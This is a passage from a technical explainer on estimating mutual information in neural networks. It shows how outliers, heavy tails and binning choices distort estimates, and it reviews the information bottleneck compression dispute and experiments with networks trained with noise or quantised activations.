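Now suppose that only X has 1,000 added to it on one token in a thousand, and that Y is X's Gaussian part plus independent noise of variance 0.01. X and Y are nearly identical on the other 999 tokens. Their covariance is still 1, but X's variance is 1,000, so their correlation is only about 0.03 and the Gaussian formula gives a mutual information of about 0.0005 nats.

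Anyone who sees X can tell whether it includes the extra 1,000, subtract it, and recover the Gaussian part. The outlier therefore removes essentially no information, and the mutual information between X and Y is the same as between the Gaussian part and Y, ½ log(1 + 1/0.01) ≈ 2.31 nats. The formula misses more than 99.9% of it. Because Y is Gaussian here, the estimate is guaranteed to be a lower bound, but it is so far below the true value that it is nearly useless.

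A single outlying token in a thousand can thus make the formula give more than 3 nats when the true value is almost zero, or almost zero when the true value is more than 2 nats. Gaussian estimates of synergy are subject to both kinds of error because they subtract several such terms from one another. In these two examples, leaving out the outlying token brings the formula to within 0.01 nats of the true value, because the remaining data are jointly Gaussian. This works only for outliers that form a separate group, as massive activations do.

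### Smooth tails and a shared scale

Smooth tails distort the Gaussian estimate less than isolated outliers do, at least when the tails are moderate. Two Gaussian variables with a correlation of 0.75 have 0.41 nats of mutual information. Czyż and colleagues lengthened the tails by raising each value's magnitude to the power 1.5 and keeping its sign, which raises the kurtosis from 3 to about 5.9. The Gaussian estimate still matched the true value to one decimal place. Cubing the values instead raises the kurtosis to about 46 and lowers the correlation to 0.62, so the formula gives 0.24 nats. The true value is still 0.41 nats because cubing is invertible.

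Student's t distribution causes a different problem, because the formula can miss what one variable's magnitude reveals about the other's. A pair (X, Y) from a two-dimensional t distribution with ν degrees of freedom consists of two Gaussian values, both multiplied by √(ν/U), where U is drawn independently from a chi-squared distribution with ν degrees of freedom. If X is huge in magnitude, U was probably small, so Y is probably large in magnitude too. But if the Gaussian values are independent, X reveals nothing about Y's sign, and the formula gives 0 because it responds only to linear relationships.

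Czyż and colleagues use an exact result by Arellano-Valle and colleagues for the missing amount. For vectors with m and n coordinates, the true information is the Gaussian value for the underlying variables plus

c = g(ν) − g(ν+m) − g(ν+n) + g(ν+m+n),

where g(k) = log Γ(k/2) − (k/2)ψ(k/2), Γ is the gamma function (a continuous version of the factorial) and ψ is the derivative of its logarithm. For two single variables the correction is 0.224 nats at one degree of freedom and 0.042 nats at three. (With one degree of freedom the variance is infinite and a correlation does not exist, so the value of 0 comes from applying the formula to the underlying Gaussian variables.)

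The error of 0.042 nats grows with the number of coordinates, because the length of a vector with more coordinates gives a more precise estimate of the shared scale. With three degrees of freedom and two vectors of 100 coordinates each, the formula misses about 1.53 nats. For two parts of the same residual stream, dividing by the length of the whole vector, as RMSNorm does, would remove a shared scale of this kind, but it would remain in raw activations.

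Finite samples cause the opposite error, an overestimate. With one degree of freedom and two coordinates on each side, the true value is 0.4 nats, but canonical correlation analysis gave 1.5 on average from samples of 10,000 points. The largest draw in a sample can dominate the whole covariance matrix, and because one small U enlarges all four coordinates together, it acts like the shared outlier above. Compressing the tails first with the inverse hyperbolic sine, a function that is close to linear near zero and logarithmic far from it, lowered the estimate to 0.0. This removed the spurious correlation, but the formula still missed the dependence due to the shared scale.

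The Gaussian formula also misses dependence when one variable controls only the spread of another. Reinhardt and colleagues simulated a system in which the signal changed the variances and covariance of two outputs but not their averages. They could not use the Gaussian approximation because the signal and outputs had zero correlation.

### Ranks instead of values

Mutual information does not change when each variable is stretched or squeezed separately, so an analyst can reshape heavy-tailed variables before applying the Gaussian formula. The theory behind this uses copulas. A copula is the joint distribution of the variables after each value is replaced with its percentile, so it describes their dependence and ignores their separate distributions. *Mutual information is copula entropy* (Ma and Sun, 2008) proves that mutual information equals the negative of the copula's entropy. *An Information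 Theoretic Approach to Statistical Dependence* (Calsaverini and Vicente, 2009) reaches the same result and notes that ordinary correlation underestimates dependence when the separate distributions are not Gaussian.

Ince, Giordano and colleagues (2016), in *A statistical framework for neuroimaging data analysis based on mutual information*, turned this into a practical estimator for brain recordings, the Gaussian copula method:

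1. Rank the N values of each variable and divide each rank by N + 1.
2. Replace the result with the matching point on a standard Gaussian, so that 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.975 becomes 1.96.
3. Apply the Gaussian formula to the new values.

In a sample of 1,000 tokens, the largest value becomes about 3.09 whether it was originally 4 or 1,000, so no single token can dominate the covariance any more. The table shows how the method performs on very large samples.

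| Example | Gaussian formula (nats) | Gaussian copula method (nats) | True value (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared outlier | 3.11 | 0.00006 | 0.008 |
| Outlier in X only | 0.0005 | 1.90 | 2.31 |
| Cubes of two Gaussians with correlation 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom, no correlation | 0 | 0 | 0.042 |
| y = \|x\| plus noise of variance 0.01 | 0 | 0 | about 1.7 |

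The method completely corrects the error for the cubed variables and most of the error in the outlier examples. When only X has an outlier, the estimate is still 0.4 nats too low, because the outlying tokens occupy the top ranks and slightly shift the ranks of all the others. The formula is very sensitive to such shifts when the underlying correlation is close to 1.

Converting each variable to a Gaussian cannot correct the errors in the last two rows, where the dependence itself is not Gaussian. As van den Berg, Halekoh and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards a pretrained deep learning estimator of the Linfoot informational correlation*, making each variable Gaussian does not make the pair jointly Gaussian. Ince and colleagues give the absolute-value case as an extreme example of what their estimator misses, and also expect it to underestimate dependence in t-distributed data. Czyż and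 colleagues found that converting each coordinate to a Gaussian made canonical correlation analysis less accurate on Student's t data. Calsaverini and Vicente suggest fitting a copula from the t family instead, which can represent a shared scale.

For two single variables, the copula estimate is a lower bound on the mutual information, apart from sampling error, because each variable is Gaussian after step 2. *The Physics Behind ML-based Quark-Gluon Taggers* (2025) uses it as a baseline in particle physics and attributes any information above it to nonlinear structure, heavy tails or asymmetry. This comparison only works if ρ is the correlation after the transformation. With the raw correlation, the shared outlier would put the baseline 3 nats above the true value.

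Ince and colleagues describe the estimate as a lower bound for vectors too, but the error identity does not support that. Ranking transforms each coordinate separately, and a vector can have Gaussian coordinates without being jointly Gaussian, which leaves J(X) and J(Y) above zero. Suppose each of two layers has a pair of units that normally agree to within about 0.001, and the layers are normally independent. On one token in a thousand, the units in each pair take opposite signs, in both layers at once, and the first units of the two layers have a correlation of 0.9. Every unit is exactly Gaussian, so ranking changes nothing. But the difference between the units in each pair is heavy-tailed, because it is almost zero except on the rare tokens, and its outliers occur on the same tokens in both layers. The correlation between these differences leads the vector formula to give 0.83 nats, while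 the true information is below 0.01. *Mutual Information and Conditional Mean Prediction Error* (2014) proves lower bounds for vectors, but only for certain input distributions. Some newer estimators train a neural network to transform each vector as a whole.

Foster and Grassberger give a lower bound on mutual information that depends only on Spearman's correlation, the correlation between two variables' ranks. A Spearman correlation of 0.90, for instance, implies at least 0.76 nats, and 0.52 implies at least 0.15. They suggest using the bound to check other estimators, since any estimate well below it must be wrong. They also used it to find unusual structure in gene activity data from human immune cells, where a few pairs of genes had Spearman correlations below 0.1 in magnitude but estimated mutual information above 0.3 nats. Plots of these pairs suggested two populations of cells that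 behaved differently. A mixture of ordinary tokens and tokens with massive activations could produce the same pattern.

### An upper bound when the noise is known

The Gaussian assumption becomes reliably conservative in one situation, where a network adds Gaussian noise whose variance the analyst knows. Let Z = X + N, where X has variance P and the independent noise N has variance σ². Then

I(X;Z) = h(Z) − h(N).

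The second term is exact because the noise really is Gaussian. Only h(Z) needs an approximation, and a Gaussian with the same variance can only make it larger. The result is

I(X;Z) ≤ ½ log(1 + P/σ²),

whatever the distribution of X. Heavy tails cannot break this bound, though they can make it very loose. Take the outlier variable from the earlier examples, with its variance of 1,000, and add noise of variance 1. The bound is 3.45 nats. The true value is only about 0.35, of which 0.347 comes from the ordinary Gaussian part and 0.008 from knowing whether the token is the outlier.

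The loose bound can lead privacy algorithms to add far more noise than they need. PAC Privacy, a framework for limiting what an observer can infer from a program's output, adds noise until a bound on the information meets a chosen target. Its standard algorithms use the vector form of the bound, ½ log det(I + Σ_X Σ_N⁻¹), where I is the identity matrix. Zhang and Vorobeychik (2025) prove in *Breaking the Gaussian Barrier* that the gap between this bound and the true information is exactly the negentropy of the noisy output, so it closes only if that output is Gaussian. In the example above, noise of variance 1 already limits the information to 0.35 nats. An algorithm that relied on the bound would add noise of variance 970 to guarantee the same limit, which would obscure the ordinary values.

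The guarantee also depends on the true variance, which a sample may underestimate. A sample of 1,000 tokens misses a one-in-a-thousand outlier about 37% of the time. The measured variance is then about 1, so the calculated bound of 0.347 nats is slightly below the true information. The algorithms that Zhang and Vorobeychik describe guard against this by requiring a fixed limit on the output's length and adding a safety margin to the estimated covariance.

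RMSNorm provides such a limit in a language model, because it fixes the squared length of a vector with d coordinates at about d before the learned scaling factors are applied. If the network adds independent noise of variance σ² to every coordinate before that scaling, the noisy vector carries at most (d/2) log(1 + 1/σ²) nats about the original. For 4,096 coordinates and unit noise, that is about 1,420 nats. This bound is large, but calculating it requires no samples and no assumption about the activations. It applies to later layers only if the network itself adds the noise. If the noise is added only in the analysis, those layers still receive the exact vector.

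## Binning and the dispute over compression during training

Binning requires no assumption about the shape of a distribution. It replaces each activation with the interval it falls in, so information measures can be calculated by counting. But the analyst has to choose the intervals, and this choice is central to the dispute about whether neural networks compress their inputs during training. The dispute grew out of information bottleneck theory.

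### The information bottleneck objective

Naftali Tishby and colleagues introduced the information bottleneck in 1999 as a way to keep the relevant part of a variable and discard the rest. For an input X and a label Y, the method looks for the representation T that minimises

I(X;T) − β I(T;Y),

where β sets how much a bit about the label is worth compared with a bit about the input. Take the earlier example of four equally likely pictures of black and white cats and dogs, and let Y be the animal. An exact copy of the picture holds 2 bits about X and 1 bit about Y, so it scores 2 − β. A unit that only separates cats from dogs scores 1 − β, and a constant scores 0. Since lower is better, the cat unit beats the copy for every β, and it beats the constant when β is above 1.

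Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015), in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, applied the idea to deep networks by treating each hidden layer as T. They argued that layers should compress the input because compression helps a network generalise to new examples. Their argument uses a bound for variables with finitely many values. With n examples, the error in the estimate of I(T;Y) is at most of order K|Y|/√n, where |Y| is the number of labels and K is the number of values T can take. They approximate K as 2 to the power I(X;T), so removing one bit of information about the input halves K, which tightens the bound as much as quadrupling the data would.

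They concluded from this that compression is "necessary for generalization", but the bound doesn't support a claim that strong. It limits the worst-case error, so a small K guarantees a small error. A large K only removes that guarantee, so a network could keep every bit of its input and still generalise well.

### How Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby measured compression

Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby put the theory to the test in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017). Their main network was tiny. Its input was a string of 12 binary digits, its label was a single bit, and between them were hidden layers of 10, 7, 5, 4 and 3 tanh units. At each stage of training, the measurement went as follows:

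1. Run all 4,096 possible inputs through the network and record every activation.
2. Divide the range from −1 to 1 into 30 equal bins, each 1/15 wide, and replace each activation with its bin number.
3. Treat a layer's list of bin numbers as a single symbol T, and count how often each symbol occurs, both overall and for each label.

Because the network is deterministic, each input determines its symbol, so H(T|X) is zero and I(X;T) equals the entropy of the symbols. I(X;T) is 12 bits if every input produces a different symbol and 11 bits if the inputs share symbols in pairs. The method therefore measures how many inputs fall into the same bins as each other. I(X;T) has no sampling error because the count includes every possible input.

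They plotted the results on an information plane, with a layer's information about the input on the horizontal axis and its information about the label on the vertical axis. Each layer is a point that moves as training proceeds. Averaged over 50 networks, the points first moved up and to the right, as the layers gained information about both input and label. In the second, much longer phase, the points drifted left, as the layers' estimated information about the input fell while they kept or gained information about the label. The two phases became known as fitting and compression.

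Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed the network's ability to generalise to the compression phase. When they trained on only 5% of the data, the layers also lost information about the label during compression, which they took as a sign of overfitting. They found that deeper networks went through the phases faster, and proposed this as a reason why depth helps.

They also proposed that stochastic gradient descent causes the compression. This method computes each weight update from a random batch of examples. Early in training, different batches mostly give updates in similar directions, so the average gradient is large compared with its variation (the drift phase). Later the variation dominates and the weights move mostly at random (the diffusion phase). They argued that this random movement spreads the weights as widely as a low training error allows, which maximises H(X|T), the uncertainty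 about the input given the layer, and therefore lowers I(X;T).

### Saturation in a three-neuron network

Saxe and colleagues reproduced the two phases with the original code, then showed that a much simpler mechanism can produce the compression phase. Their model has one input, one hidden unit and one output. The input X is Gaussian with variance 1, the hidden unit computes tanh(wX), and they sort the result into the same 30 bins. Because tanh is monotonic, they can calculate the probability of each bin from the Gaussian distribution of X, without training or sampling.

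The table shows the resulting estimates for several weights, along with those for a ReLU unit with bins of the same width.

| Weight w | Binned information, tanh (bits) | Binned information, ReLU (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 4.9 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 5.1 |
| 100 | 1.2 | 6.8 |

With a small weight, tanh is almost linear and the activations occupy only a few bins near zero. A weight of 1 spreads them almost evenly over all 30 bins, so the estimate is close to its maximum of log₂ 30, or 4.91 bits. At a weight of 10, the unit saturates: inputs above about 0.17 fall in the top bin and inputs below about −0.17 in the bottom one. The estimate then falls towards 1 bit, which encodes the sign of X. A ReLU unit does not saturate for positive inputs, so its estimate keeps rising by about half a bit each time the weight doubles.

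The true information is still infinite in every row. With w = 10, for example, inputs of 0.5 and 1 give activations of about 0.99991 and 0.999999996. These activations share a bin, but they are different numbers, so the inputs can be recovered from them.

During training, a tanh network goes through the same sequence as in the table. The weights start small, and while they are small, the network can compute only a nearly linear function. To solve a nonlinear task, training has to increase the weights until some units leave the linear range. Histograms of the replicated network confirmed that the activations in its last layers ended up in the two outermost bins.

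### ReLU, full-batch and linear experiments

If saturation causes the compression phase, replacing tanh with ReLU should remove it. ReLU activations have no upper limit, so Saxe and colleagues trained each network first, found its smallest and largest activations over all of training, and placed 100 equal bins between them. Information about the input rose throughout training in every ReLU layer. Two other estimators, one based on kernel densities and one on distances between neighbouring points, showed the same difference between tanh and ReLU. Softsign, which saturates at both ends but more gradually than tanh, showed only modest compression.

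One test of the proposed role of randomness computed each update from the full training set, which leaves no random batches and so no diffusion. The tanh networks still compressed about as much as before. ReLU and linear networks, meanwhile, went through the change from drift to diffusion without compressing. The theoretical argument also confuses two kinds of uncertainty. Random updates make the weights vary between training runs, but H(X|T) measures uncertainty about which input a single trained network received. Even when the weights vary widely between runs, the activations of any one network may still identify its input.

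The linear experiments do not rely on an estimator of mutual information. A "teacher" network with random weights labels Gaussian inputs and adds noise to the labels, and a linear "student" network learns from these examples. The student's activations are exactly Gaussian, so the mutual information has an exact formula once the analyst adds Gaussian noise of variance 1 to the hidden layer. The mutual information rose during training and did not fall. The student generalised well in one experiment and overfitted badly in another, but its information about the input followed a similar curve in both.

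Tanh networks trained on 30% of the data, however, compressed strongly while overfitting. The experiments therefore include networks that compress and generalise, networks that do only one, and networks that do neither. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that compression explains generalisation, at least when compression is measured this way. Saxe and colleagues gave all the inputs to the linear networks the same variance, so they did not examine data that vary much more in some directions than in others, as real data often do.

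### How one extreme value sets the resolution

The ReLU result has a weakness of its own, because the largest activation determines the width of all the bins. When bins are narrow compared with the spread of the data, the entropy of a binned Gaussian variable is about

log₂(4.13 σ/Δ),

where σ is the standard deviation and Δ is the bin width. For 1,000 values with a standard deviation of 1, the range is about −3.3 to 3.3. Dividing it into 100 bins gives a width of 0.066 and an entropy of about 6 bits, ignoring a small sampling bias. Adding one value of 1,000 widens the bins to about 10, so all of the original values share a bin and the entropy drops to about 0.01 bits, the same as in the earlier example with thirty bins.

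The loss grows gradually with the size of the extreme value. Adding a value of 10 leaves about 5 bits, and adding one of 100 leaves about 2. An analyst would need about 15,000 bins to restore the original resolution after adding the value of 1,000.

Saxe and colleagues defend their rule by noting that it gives the same answer as an infinite row of equal bins, because bins beyond the largest activation would stay empty. This is correct, so the rule never cuts off a large value. But each bin is still a hundredth of the range wide, so the largest activation anywhere in training sets the resolution for every layer at every stage.

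The apparent trend can reverse depending on whether the range is set once for all of training or separately at each stage. With a single range, the bin width stays constant, and growing activations spread over more bins, so the estimate tends to rise. If the analyst resets the range at each stage, an outlier that grows from 10 to 100 lowers the estimate from about 5 bits to 2 while every other activation stays the same. This drop would look like a compression phase on an information plane. It could also occur in language models, because the gap in size between massive activations and the other coordinates grows during training, as McClendon and colleagues found in Pythia.

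Equal-width bins fail almost completely in a large language model. One coordinate of LLaMA2-13B has a value of about −1,278 at the first token. If its other values stay within a few units of zero over a sequence of 4,096 tokens, 100 equal bins put the first token in one bin and all the others in another, so the entropy is about 0.003 bits whatever the text. In Gemma 3 27B, the largest magnitude is about 22,300 times the median, so an analyst would need more than 22,000 bins to make each one as narrow as the median magnitude.

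### Equal-count bins

Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019), in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, identified this problem in the ReLU experiments. The largest activations in their own ReLU networks differed by up to two orders of magnitude between layers and stages of training. If the same 100 bins cover every layer and stage, all the activations of a layer whose largest activation is a hundredth of the overall maximum fall into the first bin, and the layer's estimated information is zero.

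They replaced equal-width bins with bins that each contain the same number of distinct activation values. To set the bin edges for each layer at each stage of training, their method pools the activations of all units, removes repeated values, and divides the rest equally among the bins. It then converts each activation vector to a list of bin numbers and calculates the entropy of the lists, as before.

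The results of Chelombiev and colleagues fit neither side's account. They used the same 12-bit task and similar small networks, and trained 50 ReLU networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Some compressed first and then fitted, some only fitted, and in others the hidden layers did neither. When averaged over all 50 networks, fitting and compression mostly cancelled out. Tanh networks still compressed the most, but networks with certain activation functions that do not saturate at both ends, including ELU and Swish (smooth relatives of ReLU), also compressed on average. Saturation is therefore sufficient but not necessary for measured compression.

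Adding L2 regularisation, a penalty on the squared size of the weights, made ReLU networks compress strongly late in training and continue to improve on test data. Smaller weights produce smaller activations, which would be enough to lower the estimate if the bins were fixed. But the estimate used equal-count bins, whose edges scale with the activations, so multiplying all of a layer's activations by the same number leaves each one in the same bin. The penalty must therefore have changed the activations relative to one another, for instance by making more units output exactly zero.

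The same property makes equal-count bins resistant to outliers. If 1,001 distinct values fill 100 bins, each bin holds about ten, and a value of 1,000 is just one of those in the top bin. The entropy stays at about log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits.

But any set of distinct values would give the same 6.6 bits. A unit whose activations all lie within a millionth of 0.5 gets the same entropy as one that ranges from −100 to 100, because equal-count bins adjust their widths to the density of the data. If a layer collapsed until its activations differed only by rounding errors, the method would magnify those errors and could miss the collapse. It can detect only changes in the relations between units or in the number of exact repeats.

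Pooling the units also hides variation in outlier features. In the earlier example, where 10 of 4,096 Gaussian coordinates have a standard deviation of 20 instead of 1, the ordinary coordinates determine nearly all of the bin edges, and the two outermost of 100 bins start at about ±2.4. Around 91% of an outlier feature's values fall into those two bins, so its binned values have about 2 bits of entropy. Giving each coordinate its own bins would avoid this, but would make all coordinates look equally variable.

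### EDGE and the claim of poor estimates

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby replied that the ReLU experiments had missed the compression because of poor estimates of mutual information. Noshad, Zeng and Hero (2018), in *Scalable Mutual Information Estimation using Dependence Graphs*, set out to settle the matter with a new estimator called EDGE. It works in four steps:

1. Shift every coordinate by a random offset, divide it by a width ε and round down, so that each vector falls into a cell of a grid.
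2. Assign the occupied cells at random to a limited number of buckets, which keeps memory use and running time proportional to the number of samples.
3. For each pair of an input bucket i and a layer bucket j, compare the number of joint occurrences N_ij with the number expected if the two were independent, N_i M_j/N, and average the logarithm of the ratio over the samples.
4. Repeat with several widths and combine the results, using weights that cancel the largest error terms.

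Using the EDGE estimator on MNIST handwritten digits, Noshad and colleagues found "some degree of compression in all of the hidden layers" for both tanh and ReLU, averaged over 20 random starts. The layer sizes were the same as in a network where Saxe and colleagues had found no ReLU compression. Noshad and colleagues also reported that the upper bound from the kernel density method used in that earlier work can be twice its lower bound, which leaves a lot of room for error. However, they trained with Adam, while the earlier experiment used stochastic gradient descent, so the estimator was not the only difference.

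The appeal to accuracy has a deeper problem. Apart from a cap on extreme values, step 3 gives the ordinary mutual information between two sets of bins. When every image has its own input bucket, this equals the entropy of the layer's buckets, which again depends on how many inputs share each bucket. The proof that EDGE converges to the true value also requires the joint density to be at most a fixed multiple of the product of the separate densities. A deterministic network with continuous inputs violates this condition because its true information is infinite. If the dataset is instead treated as the complete set of inputs, the true value stays at log₂ n, so a perfectly accurate estimator would show no compression.

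More data would not help either. The cell width in EDGE is proportional to N^(−1/(2d)), where N is the number of samples and d is the total number of input and layer coordinates. With the 784 pixels of an MNIST image and a layer of 20 units, going from 1,000 to 60,000 images narrows the cells by about 0.3%. The estimates therefore depend on a nearly fixed width, as they do with ordinary binning.

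EDGE handles single outliers better than bins that stretch from the smallest to the largest activation. Its cell width depends on the number of samples, not on the range, so an extreme value falls in its own cell without widening the others. But the width is in the units of the activations, so rescaling a layer can change the estimate.

### Artefacts and real changes

Changing only the bins can make the original compression phase disappear. Saxe and colleagues took the same tanh network and spaced the bins evenly in each unit's net input, the value before tanh, which makes the bins very narrow for outputs near −1 and 1. Most layers then showed no compression. The measured fall in information about the input was therefore an artefact of the bins, and the network could still tell its inputs apart.

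Activations did, however, crowd near −1 and 1, so many inputs moved closer together in the hidden layers, and equal-width binning detected the change. *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* also treats much of the compression in the literature as geometric, a change in the distances between activations rather than a loss of information. Such crowding could destroy information in a network that adds noise to its activations or rounds them when it computes. In an ordinary network, the bins exist only in the analysis, and it is unclear whether tolerance to such coarse rounding is related to generalisation.

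Chelombiev and colleagues looked for a link between compression and test accuracy by giving each network a compression score, based on how far a layer's information estimate ends up below its peak. Compression did not correlate significantly with test accuracy in the hidden layers. It did in the output layer, but this may be a consequence of learning the task. A confident classifier gives almost the same output for every example of a class, so its outputs cluster around a few points whether or not earlier layers have discarded information.

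The clearest case of a network discarding information comes from a linear experiment by Saxe and colleagues, in which the answer depended on only 30 of 100 inputs. They measured the hidden layer's information about the relevant and irrelevant inputs separately, with the same added noise as before. Information about the 70 irrelevant inputs rose and then fell, while information about the relevant ones grew. The information bottleneck theory predicts this kind of selective forgetting, but here it happened during fitting, with no separate phase afterwards. The total information about the input kept rising, so an information plane would not have shown the forgetting.

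Networks can perform well without strict compression. *A Critical Review of Information Bottleneck Theory* (Alomrani, 2021) cites networks that are invertible by design, meaning that the input can be reconstructed exactly from any layer. Every layer therefore carries the same information about the input throughout training, yet these networks performed as well as the best conventional networks of the time.

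## Making the information finite with noise or discrete activations

Binning activations only for the analysis discards differences that the network can still use. Some researchers have therefore changed the network itself so that its mutual information is finite and depends on its weights. They either add random noise to the activations while the network runs or restrict each activation to a limited set of values.

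### Why the network has to change

Amjad and Geiger (2018), in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle*, examined whether a classifier can be trained directly on the information bottleneck objective. Their theorem on infinite information implies that this objective is infinite for almost all weights when the network uses units such as tanh or leaky ReLU, so training cannot use it to choose between sets of weights.

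Plain ReLU networks can be exceptions to the theorem, as can networks with step functions, but only if different inputs produce exactly the same activations. *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* shows that if a margin separates two classes, a ReLU network can output a value within 1/8 of 0 for one class and within 1/8 of 1 for the other. Two more ReLU units can then clip these values to exactly 0 and 1, so the output carries at most 1 bit. If the outputs for one class vary continuously, even within a range of one millionth, the information is infinite.

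Noise makes the information finite without such coincidences, but it has to be part of the network. In the earlier network with one hidden unit, dividing w₁ by ten and multiplying w₂ by ten lowered the analyst's estimate but left the output unchanged. If the network itself adds the noise, the larger w₂ amplifies it ten times as much, and the output becomes less reliable. The lower information then reflects a real difference between the two networks. The data processing inequality also holds again, because later layers receive only the noisy activations.

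### Kernel density estimation as assumed noise

Kernel density estimation adds noise only in the analysis. Kolchinsky and Tracey (2017), in *Estimating Mixture Entropy with Pairwise Distances*, derived bounds on the entropy of a mixture of Gaussians. To apply them to a layer, an analyst imagines a round Gaussian cloud of standard deviation σ centred on each of the N activation vectors tᵢ. A point drawn from one of these clouds then carries at most

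−(1/N) Σᵢ log₂[ (1/N) Σⱼ exp(−‖tᵢ − tⱼ‖² / 2σ²) ]

bits about which input it came from. Replacing 2σ² with 8σ² gives a lower bound. The estimate ranges from 0, when all the vectors coincide, to log₂ N, when they are all far apart.

With two equally likely inputs whose activations are σ apart, the bounds are about 0.09 and 0.32 bits. At a distance of 10σ, both are 1 bit. Kolchinsky and Tracey prove that the bounds converge whenever every pair of points is either very close together or very far apart, so the method works best on tightly clustered activations.

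The formula depends only on distances relative to σ, so the effect of a fixed σ depends on the scale of the activations. Suppose σ is 0.1 and two inputs give activations that differ by 1%. If the activations are about 1, the gap is 0.01 and the information is about 0.002 bits. If they are about 1,000, the gap is 10 and the information is 1 bit.

No single noise width suits a layer with massive activations. The massive value in LLaMA2-13B varies between sequences with a standard deviation of 14.6. If that variation is Gaussian, adding noise with σ = 0.1 leaves the value with about 7.2 bits of information, compared with 2.6 bits for an ordinary coordinate with a standard deviation of 0.6. Yet removing such variation in the related model LLaMA2-7B left accuracy almost unchanged. Raising σ to 14.6 reduces the massive value's information to 0.5 bits, but leaves the ordinary coordinate with only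 about 0.001 bits.

According to Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021), in *Information Bottleneck*, this estimator was Saxe and colleagues' response to Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's objections to their binning. On MNIST digits, Saxe and colleagues again found no compression phase with ReLU. This supports their binning results less than it seems to, because growing activations raise the estimate under a fixed σ just as they do under a fixed bin width, even if their relative arrangement stays the same.

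### Networks trained with noise

Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, put the noise into the network. Each hidden layer computes

T_ℓ = f_ℓ(T_{ℓ−1}) + Z_ℓ,

where Z_ℓ is fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation β in every coordinate, during training as well as measurement. The noise had to be small enough for the network to resemble an ordinary one. On MNIST, a tanh network without noise made 50 errors on average. It made 51 with β = 0.1, but 86 with β = 0.2 and about 2,200 with β = 0.5. At the lower noise levels, the hidden layers also resembled those of the noiseless network.

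Their estimator uses the known noise:

1. Run every input through the network, record the layer's values just before it adds its own noise, and place a Gaussian cloud of width β on each. The entropy of this mixture approximates h(T).
2. Run each input many times with different noise in the earlier layers, and build a separate mixture for it. The average entropy of these mixtures approximates h(T|X).
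3. Subtract the second entropy from the first.

The clouds look like those in kernel density estimation, but here they describe noise that the network actually adds. Goldfeld and colleagues proved that the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n samples, but it also contains a term that grows exponentially with the number of units, and every estimator needs exponentially many samples. For the small 12-bit network of Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby, whose widest hidden layer has 10 units, the theorem required 4 billion samples to guarantee an error below about 0.8 nats. In practice the estimates stabilized at about 4 million samples.

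Goldfeld and colleagues trained a single tanh unit, with β = 0.01, to separate the inputs −3, −1 and 1 from the input 3. The weight starts at zero, so all four inputs give the same output and the information is zero. As the weight grows, the outputs move apart, and the information would reach 2 bits if they were completely distinct. Then tanh saturates, and the outputs for −3, −1 and 1 merge one after another. If they merged completely, the information would fall to 1.5 bits after two had merged and to 0.81 bits after all three had. The fall in information reflects clustering, in which inputs of the same class move so close together that the noise hides the differences between them.

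The full 12-bit network behaved similarly with β = 0.005. Information in its fifth layer rose until epoch 28 and fell from about epoch 80 as the activations gathered in the corners of their range. Binned entropy had different values but followed the same trends, and this agreement supports the geometric reading of the original binned experiments.

Clustering also occurred without saturation. A linear version of the network compressed, and so did a network of two leaky ReLU units, which contradicts the claim by Saxe and colleagues that compression requires an activation function that saturates at both ends. Plain ReLU networks showed almost no compression. Many of their activations gathered at zero, but others kept growing, and the information gained from this spread offset the loss. In a network with fixed noise, such growth actually protects information, because the noise obscures larger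 signals less.

The noise level can also determine whether compression appears. With β = 0.01 instead of 0.005, the tanh units still saturated and the activations still clustered, but the information barely fell. The stronger noise had hidden the differences within each cluster before the cluster tightened, so most of the remaining change came from clusters moving apart, which raises the information.

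The experiments gave little evidence that compression improves generalisation. In the compressing tanh network, the test loss began to rise around epoch 3,200, while two layers were still compressing. A penalty that kept the weight matrices close to orthonormal almost eliminated the compression, and the network trained with it reached 98% accuracy instead of 97%, with no late rise in test loss.

Extending this approach to a language model would require retraining it with noise, and the estimator would have to handle thousands of coordinates. The noise level would also be hard to choose. A β of 0.1 is a quarter of the median magnitude in the LLaMA2-13B layer, but less than a ten-thousandth of the layer's largest value.

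### Exact information in quantised networks

Rounding the activations removes the need for noise. Lorenzen and colleagues trained networks that round each activation to one of 2ᵏ equally spaced values between the layer's smallest and largest activations before passing it to the next layer. As with the original bins, I(X;T) is the entropy of a layer's rounded states, but here it is the network's true information because the rounding is part of the network. This value is exact for the 12-bit task, where the dataset contains every possible input, but for MNIST it is exact only for the images in the dataset.

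Rounding activations inside the network changes its computation, because later layers receive only the rounded values and the network is trained with them. Lorenzen and colleagues acknowledge that this could still look like moving the bins from the analysis into the network. The table shows the results for the hidden layers on the 12-bit task.

| Precision | Tanh | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | Several layers lose information, much as in the original binned plots | Similar to the binned results, which showed no compression phase |
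| 8 bits | The last hidden layer compresses; the others barely change | No compression phase |
| 32 bits | Almost no information lost | Almost no information lost |

At 8 bits, averaged over 50 runs, the output layer both fitted and compressed with either activation function. The difference between tanh and ReLU in the last hidden layer is therefore not an artefact of estimating mutual information. But the compression that the original study had reported in the earlier tanh layers with 30 bins disappeared once each unit could take 256 values. The 4-bit networks were slightly less accurate, so rounding this coarsely removes some differences that the network needs.

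On MNIST, a ReLU network whose hidden layers narrowed from 16 units to 2 showed small compression phases, but its accuracy reached only about 90%. Wider networks exceeded 95%, and their hidden layers kept nearly all the information throughout training, even at 8 bits. Because the exact calculation showed almost no change in these networks, Lorenzen and colleagues concluded that it is a limited tool for deep learning.

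If an 8-bit range had to include a massive activation of −1,278, its steps would be about 5 wide, and the network would lose most of the differences between ordinary values. Methods such as LLM.int8() avoid this, so the calculation for a simple quantised network would not describe a language model that uses one.

### Binary networks and the limits of counting

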